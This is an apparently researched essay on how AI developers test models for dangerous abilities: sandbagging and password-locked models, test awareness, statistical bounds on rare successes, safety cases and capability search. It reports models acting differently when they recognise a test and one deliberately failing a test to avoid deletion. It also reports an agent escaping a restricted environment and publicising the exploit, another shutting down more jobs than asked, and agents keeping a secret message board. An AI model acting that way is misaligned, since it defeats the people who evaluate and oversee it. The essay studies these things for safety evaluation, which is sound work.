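A model sometimes scores zero because the test is faulty. AISI, for example, once misconfigured a hacking test in a way that made it impossible to solve. Time limits and caps on the number of steps cause a less obvious error. According to McFadyen and colleagues, they can make a model's performance seem to level off when it could have made further progress.

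Strict scoring can also understate the danger. ExploitGym gives models known flaws in widely used software and two hours to exploit each one, and it counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks under this rule, and on 226 when they counted break-ins by any route. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15 successes to 36. The strict rule suits a study of how well models exploit a particular flaw, but the larger figures are better for judging the threat, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

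Faults in a test can also inflate scores. Many hacking challenges have published solutions, which a model with internet access could look up. OpenAI blocked the sites that carried solutions before it tested gpt-oss with a web browser. Testers who correct only the faults that lower scores will overstate what the model can do.

### Planted abilities

Even when better prompts or fine-tuning raise a model's score, testers do not know how much ability remains hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password showed the model's true ability, which the researchers then tried to recover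 without using the password.

Fine-tuning on correct examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples, probably because a worked solution contains far more information than the letter of a correct option and is harder for the model to memorise.

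The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it overtook the weaker model but often stayed far below its own true ability, however many examples they added. This seriously limits tests of advanced models, because training a model on examples from people who are worse at the task may not bring out its full ability.

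Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers, but no examples of them. In one version, the researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so poor at the subject that it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

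The recovered ability often extended beyond the examples. When the researchers had hidden several abilities in one model, examples from one subject could unlock others, even those behind different passwords. But examples from a subject where they had hidden nothing were not very effective. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on an unrelated task will bring out a hidden ability it hasn't thought to look for.

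*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found the same sensitivity to examples in a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. One group of researchers trained versions of the model to underperform on certain tests, and another tried to restore the missing performance. Better prompts did not reliably restore it, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task did so fully in every case. The same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of versions that nobody had trained to underperform, which suggests that ordinary testing had understated their abilities too.

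Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than those that are hidden naturally, because the brief training used to hide them may leave the strong behaviour mostly intact. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some networks from the start to hide part of their ability. Recovering it took 2 to 4 times as much data as for networks trained to hide it afterwards. That is still not much data, so the experiments suggest that before accepting a low score on a dangerous task, a developer should fine-tune the model on at least a few correct examples of it. This is hardest for tasks so dangerous that nobody should write the examples, where testers have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

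### Worst-case fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate the danger of misuse partly by counting how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates measure what an ordinary user would encounter, but a skilled attacker can change the weights. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make gpt-oss, using a method that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning.

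They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they took a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods on it:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Its general abilities survived.
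2. For biology, they trained it to answer expert-level questions with the help of a web browser.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and was one point ahead on that test. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside tests.

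Hacking scores barely improved. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were general mistakes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and training on more hacking exercises did little to correct them.

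They also estimated, from the results of repeated attempts, that the model would need about 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking either. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

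This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it shows only the most that one expert team achieved with 2025 methods, not a true upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might restore some of the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The weights will also remain available as methods improve. If general weaknesses limited the model's hacking, better scaffolds could help it more than further training on hacking did.

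The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

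### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, November 2025) reported that the rate had risen from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for some experimental models. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites later AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who look for such remarks would miss most cases.

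The most recent figures come from Anthropic, which uses tools that examine a model's internal states. It found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives rates of 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages are not comparable with the 80% for Opus 4.6, because they count only cases in which recognising the test seems to have influenced the model's behaviour. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

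A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

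That may help explain a result from the same month. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The line disclosed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the newer model may have responded to the purpose. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

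These studies measure how models behave, and their ability could be unaffected. But a model can also hold back on a test of ability. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often this happens. Even for ordinary behaviour, cheema argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information about how much recognising a test changes what the model does, or in which direction.

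High scores remain informative, because a model that writes a working exploit has the ability to write one. Low scores become harder to interpret. Let $p$ be the developer's estimate, before testing, of the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and $m$ the chance that the test would miss it. If the test never detects an ability that isn't there, the chance that the model has the ability despite a low score is

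$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{low score}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model has a capability is 20% before testing. If the test misses one capable model in ten, a low score reduces that probability to about 2%. If it misses half of them, the probability is still 11%. Every source of the elicitation gap raises this miss rate, $m$, but nobody knows how much it rises when models recognize that they are being tested. Developers can reduce $m$ by fine-tuning the model on correct examples before testing, and can allow for the remaining misses by lowering the score at which they require stronger safeguards.

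## What a clean test result proves about rare successes

Even testers with the best prompts and tools can run a test only a limited number of times. If a model fails at a dangerous task in every one of thousands of attempts, it may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed too rarely for the testers to have seen it. Attackers can make far more attempts than testers, so they may get a success that testing missed.

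### The 3/n bound

Let $p$ be the model's chance of success on each attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30.

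| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on success rate | Expected successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 390,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

METR gives a model six attempts at each task, so a model that fails all six could still have a success rate of more than a third on that task. After 10,000 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.0003, which still allows about 300 successes in a million attempts.

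The limit means that if the true rate were higher, testers would have seen a clean result less than 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The same arithmetic describes an attacker who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester also needs about 300 failures in a row to rule out a 1% rate. So if the true rate is right at the limit of what the test can rule out, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did will probably succeed.

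Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they sampled one answer per question, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

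Some of these may be false alarms, because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the questions at this sample size. The experiment measured how reliably models refuse, not what they can do, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that occasionally solves a very hard problem.

### How much testing very high reliability would take

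Aircraft engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer can conclude from a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For an observer with no other information, they calculated the chance that it will run for a further $t$ hours without failing as

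$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Before an observer can expect even odds of another billion hours without failure, they must see the program run for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, without failing.

The formula works almost unchanged for attempts at a task. After 10,000 failures, an observer with no other information would give the model an even chance of failing all of the next 10,000 attempts, but only about a 1% chance of failing all of the next million.

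An observer who starts with different beliefs can reach a very different conclusion from the same record. Suppose a second observer sees a 50% chance that the model cannot do the task at all, and otherwise considers every success rate equally likely. After 10,000 failures, this observer would put the chance of any success in the next million attempts at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 99% for the first observer. The trials cannot settle the disagreement, because 10,000 failures would be almost certain whether the success rate was zero or one in ten million.

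Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims very high reliability must have strong grounds for believing in it before testing begins. Engineers sometimes have such grounds, for example when a design is simple and differs only slightly from one they trust, but AI developers seldom do.

A good record with earlier models adds less than it seems to. If a method has worked $n$ times out of $n$, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to work next time with probability

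$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After eight models that turned out to be safe, this gives a 90% chance that the ninth is safe. Even that figure assumes the ninth model resembles the first eight, which is doubtful when it is a large advance over them.

Cheaper computing has made longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the message of their earlier paper but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. They wrote that as engineers run more trials, the remaining doubts shift to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. AISI's misconfigured hacking test, for example, was impossible for any model to solve, so running it 10,000 times would have appeared to show that any model's success rate was below 0.03%.

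### Where the bound breaks down

The 3/n bound assumes independent attempts, and repeated attempts at the same task are usually not independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose a model can always solve 2% of the hacking tasks an attacker might care about and can never solve the rest. A tester picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 100 times. There is a 13% chance that the model can solve none of the 100 tasks, so that the tester records 10,000 failures. A tester who treated those runs as independent would report a success rate below 0.03%, when the true rate is about 67 times that. For estimating the success rate across all the tasks, $n$ is closer to 100 than to 10,000.

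Real models behave somewhat like this. GPT-5, for example, had all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks. With a fixed number of attempts, it is usually better to try many different tasks than to repeat a few tasks many times.

Hiring a second team of testers may not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini discuss systems in which separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can work where another fails. Experiments found that this helped much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard for every team. Two testing teams could likewise both miss an ability that is hard to elicit.

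The bound also applies only to the kind of task and setting the testers sampled. Littlewood and Strigini noted that operating systems were far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. A developer faces the same difficulty after testing a model on self-contained puzzles and releasing it to people who connect it to their own tools and data.

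Attackers cause the most serious failure, because they choose their inputs. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, about spreading xenophobia, rose from about one in a million to 19%. Ten thousand clean trials with the original wording would have given a correct bound for that wording, but no protection against a user who phrased the question differently.

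### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Testers learn more than whether a query produced the dangerous behaviour if they can also measure how likely it was to do so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behaviour when the model answers it once. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion will both almost always look harmless, but a tester who can calculate these probabilities knows that the first query is more dangerous.

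Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how extreme they will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each one into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that links each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
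4. Extend the line to the share that matters after release, such as one query in 100,000.

If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, the line is

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, predicts a straight line of this kind for many distributions.

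Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 100,000 is about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. The testers in this example can therefore predict that a determined user will probably get a harmful answer, even though they never saw one in testing.

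Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual maximum probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, in place of the probability of any useful answer.

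The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, the average error was a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These large errors mostly involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

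They also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

This method improves on counting failures because it can give a developer a warning that the 3/n bound cannot. But the forecast depends on only ten queries and on the line staying straight. Jones and colleagues assumed that users' queries after release would resemble those in the test, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They also studied short answers, whereas repeated sampling takes far more computation for long tasks such as intrusions.

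### Probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling can reduce that cost. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often, and then sampled answers $x_i$ from this version. They corrected for the alteration with the formula

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

$p$ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, $q$ is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 100,000, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about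 one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers lack.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in much simpler models. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a random input of a certain type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, would make the model output a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method they tested had to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs of the model, so simply counting how often the token appeared would usually give zero.

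One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the token more likely. Another method split the model's internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token, so this method did not need to search for inputs. Both approaches beat simple counting, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

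Searching for inputs that trigger a behaviour is a poor way to estimate its probability when nobody can find such an input, and this weakness matters for safety. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is practically impossible to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the codes as random.

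*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up with similarly small models, reports that for the rarest tokens the search often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate. The paper proposes reaching a rare event in stages, since six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, have a combined chance of one in a million. This method was usually better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but recombination could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer looking for catastrophic abilities would have reason to choose the method that tends to overestimate.

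Wu and Hilton's methods can estimate the probability of rarer events than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues can, but they have only been shown to work for single tokens and artificial inputs. The forecasts work on commercial models and whole answers, but they rely on a trend continuing beyond the data. All of these methods need someone to specify the dangerous output beforehand.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

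Statisticians do have a method for things that nobody has specified. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ observations, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

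The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind appears only once. This is because an observation picked at random from the record would be new to someone who had seen all the others exactly when its kind appears once. If testers sort 1,000 sessions with a model by what the model did, and 40 kinds of behaviour occur only once, the chance that the next session will show something new is about 4%.

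Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applied this to fuzzing, which feeds software automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each distinct behaviour of the software counts as a kind, and a failure would be a new kind. Even if no input has caused a failure, $f_1/n$ gives an upper estimate of the chance that the next input will. An AI developer would want a similar estimate for a model's unknown abilities.

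The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a known guarantee for it, which holds with probability $1-\gamma$ for the true chance $U$:

$$|U - \hat{U}| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, this guarantee allows an error of 16 percentage points for 1,000 observations and 5 points for 10,000. The error is often smaller in practice, but a developer that saw no one-off behaviours in 10,000 sessions could guarantee only that the chance of a new behaviour was below about 5%. The 3/n bound is much tighter because it covers a single specified event rather than all unseen behaviours together.

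Researchers have already used the idea to estimate how much language models know. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases, then used how often each answer appeared to estimate how many more the model could name. ChatGPT-4o named 702 valid theorems, and they estimated that it knew 1,189. They say that models typically reveal only 20–50% of what they know, although their results range from 19% to 100%. They also extrapolated to 100 times as many answers as they had collected, but *STADS* (2018), a study of software testing, cites a rule of thumb that researchers should go no further than twice the original sample.

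Theorems are easier to count than abilities because they have names, whereas abilities have no natural units. If testers treat two ways of attacking a browser as one kind of behaviour, they record fewer kinds seen only once, and get a lower estimate, than if they treat them as two. The method also assumes independent observations from an unchanging source, but testers follow up interesting results, and users try new things when they get new tools. It estimates how common new behaviour is, not how harmful, and doesn't account for abilities that nobody tries to use.

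A high estimate is still a useful sign that a search is unfinished. If a tenth of the latest sessions show behaviour that testers have seen only once, they should keep looking. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that they can stop, because they may have been trying the same few things.

### The inability argument

To justify releasing a model, a developer has to connect its test results to a claim about harm. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

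Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for hacking:

1. The developer states the conclusion, that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk in the planned release.
2. It divides possible attacks into conventional and novel ones.
3. For conventional attacks, it lists combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. It tests at least the easiest, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
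4. For each combination, it chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, and sets a danger score based on how well people with different levels of skill perform.
5. It runs the tests and finds that the model scores below the danger level.
6. It argues that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

The 3/n bound strengthens step 5, because more trials can show with growing confidence that the model rarely or never succeeds at the chosen tasks. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that a model which fails these tasks cannot cause serious harm by any other conventional route. Test results cannot establish that premise, because they contain no information about attacks missing from the list or about how the tasks differ from reality.

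In the previous section's example, a test that missed one capable model in ten left a risk of about 2% after a low score. If the misses come from a poor choice of tasks, repeating them a million times will not reduce that risk further. The developer needs different tasks or a better reason to think the existing ones are adequate.

Goemans and colleagues would support the premise with expert judgement, outside review, and experiments that compare test scores with performance in realistic conditions. They acknowledge that governments may keep some attack methods secret, and that a developer has a commercial incentive to choose tasks on which its model does badly. The reasoning about the easiest attacks is also open to doubt, because a model may fail at something a human beginner finds easy and succeed at something an expert finds hard.

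Some parts of the argument have become harder to defend since 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually have to stop arguing that their models were incapable of causing serious harm, as the models crossed danger thresholds. Claude Mythos Preview has already made that argument untenable for browser exploits. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in tests. IAPS has since described a case of this, so step 6 now needs its own evidence.

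The developer cannot write a list for novel attacks, so the template relies on monitoring how people use the model after release, revising the safety case when something new appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, that monitoring may not catch misuse of openly released models in time, and that a company has strong financial reasons not to shut down its product.

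## Finding abilities that nobody thought to test for

An inability argument rests on a list of dangers, and test results cannot show that the list is complete. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that its new model has one dangerous ability, which is equally likely to lie in any of ten areas. It has perfect tests for eight of them, and the model fails every test. The chance that the model has the ability anyway is

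$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 4.8\%$$

To lower this figure, the developer would have to look in the other two areas, but in reality it does not know what they are. It can start some searches before release, but others require users.

### Expert probing

Developers often let experts explore a new model. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists red teaming among the methods it uses before releasing a model. Red teamers deliberately try to get harmful or unexpected behaviour out of a model.

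An expert can recognise a surprisingly useful answer without a scoring rule. A chemist who gets one can ask something harder and spend the rest of the day following it up. But few people have the right knowledge, those who do may have only days or weeks before release, and they tend to explore the subjects they already know.

### Automated search

A second model can do some of the exploring. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Each round has four steps:

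1. The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial examples such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes code that sets them and scores the answers. Where a task has no single right answer, a model acts as judge.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
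4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records a task as an ability if the subject consistently solves it, and as a weakness if the subject consistently fails.

When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence.

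Lu and colleagues then asked people to check the results. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged the subject's answers, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic scores at an $F_1$ of 0.86, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of answers passed by the automatic scorer that people also passed. Recall, $R$, is the share of answers passed by people that the scorer also passed. If the two were equal, both would be 0.86, and about one in seven reported successes would be a false alarm. The scorer was slightly too generous, so the actual share of false alarms would be a little higher. Agreement was also lower on the tasks that people rated very difficult, which a developer would most want to score correctly.

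After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new. Like a high Good–Turing estimate, this suggests that much remained to be found. Repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks because they all used the same scientist, so the similarity is not evidence that the search was complete. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, compared with 1,330 in 25 groups before. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, and using the method in addition to existing safety tests.

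The experiments covered only short text exchanges without tools. Someone looking for dangerous abilities would need to let the subject model work for hours, use a scientist model that does not refuse to invent dangerous tasks, and record occasional successes as well as consistent ones.

### Choosing the next test

A search goes further if each result helps to decide what to try next. For an ability that already has a scale, item response theory gives a rule. The information a task provides about a model's position on the scale is

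$$I = \alpha^2 P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the model's chance of success and $\alpha$ is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. A task with even odds gives 0.25 on this measure when $\alpha$ is 1, and a task that the model solves 99% of the time gives 0.0099, so the first is worth about 25 of the second. The scientist model in the experiments by Lu and colleagues does something similar when it checks how easily the subject solves a task and adjusts the difficulty.

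There is no scale for measuring an ability that nobody has named, so the searcher has to divide effort between following up odd results and trying things at random. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. The classifiers take little compute, so they can sift far more material than a reasoning model could practically process. The risk is that a classifier trained on known problems will mostly find problems of the same kind. Some of the effort should therefore go to random tests, which also provide the independent observations that a Good–Turing estimate requires.

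### Watching staff use the model

Employees give a model longer and messier work than most tests do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company's staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work, sometimes with little human involvement, before selected customers got access.

Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before widening the model's internal use. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a real network were hard to reproduce in a day. In one recorded incident, an earlier version of the model escaped a restricted environment and then publicised the exploit on public websites. In another, an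 earlier version shut down more jobs than its user had asked it to. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual deployment with live monitoring.

OpenAI had a similar experience with the internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement that limited, monitored use revealed unwanted behaviour that its deployment evaluations had missed.

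Most of these findings concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. But a model that breaks out of a restricted environment has also shown that it can, and testers may learn of this ability only because the model used it without being asked.

Monitoring helps only where the developer uses it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents that staff used, but not of the models in the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the investigators had used hindsight to improve the monitors at catching this kind of behaviour.

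The same investigation found that difficult tasks revealed the most about the agents' abilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their secret message board. When the agents couldn't solve a task in the intended way, they looked for other ways and showed abilities that the test did not measure. A developer could learn a lot by deliberately giving models impossible tasks, provided that the models stay isolated.

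Testing a model through everyday staff use still leaves large gaps. Employees of an AI company write a lot of software but have little reason to ask a model for help with poisoning someone, so they will discover its new coding skills much sooner than its new skills in biology.

### The attack on HAWK

Staff can use a model every day and never ask the question that would reveal one of its abilities. HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, is meant to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

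Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. If breaking a key should take $2^{128}$ steps, halving its strength in bits leaves $2^{64}$ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no real messages at risk.

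The attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in usage costs. Staff had been using the model since February, about five months before publication, and selected outside partners had had access since April. The work accounts for only two and a half days of that time, though checking the result may have taken some of the rest, and the February version may have been weaker than later ones.

Ordinary benchmarks could not have revealed this ability, because their questions have known answers and nobody knew that HAWK had this flaw. For $100,000, a developer could run a million of the short tasks that Lu and colleagues generated, at ten cents each, but none would give the model 60 hours to think. A developer also cannot spend $100,000 on every unbroken cryptographic scheme, so it needs someone who knows which problems are worth a long attempt. Expert probing therefore remains valuable even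 when automated search is almost free.

### Searching conversations after release

Once a model is public, its users try far more things than any team of testers could. Developers can look for patterns in this activity, but the conversations are private. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, was an early attempt to find these patterns without showing analysts the conversations. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, a program groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a description of each group for analysts to read. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups with too few users, so it is good at finding a new habit among thousands of people but poor at finding one skilled attacker who is doing something unique.

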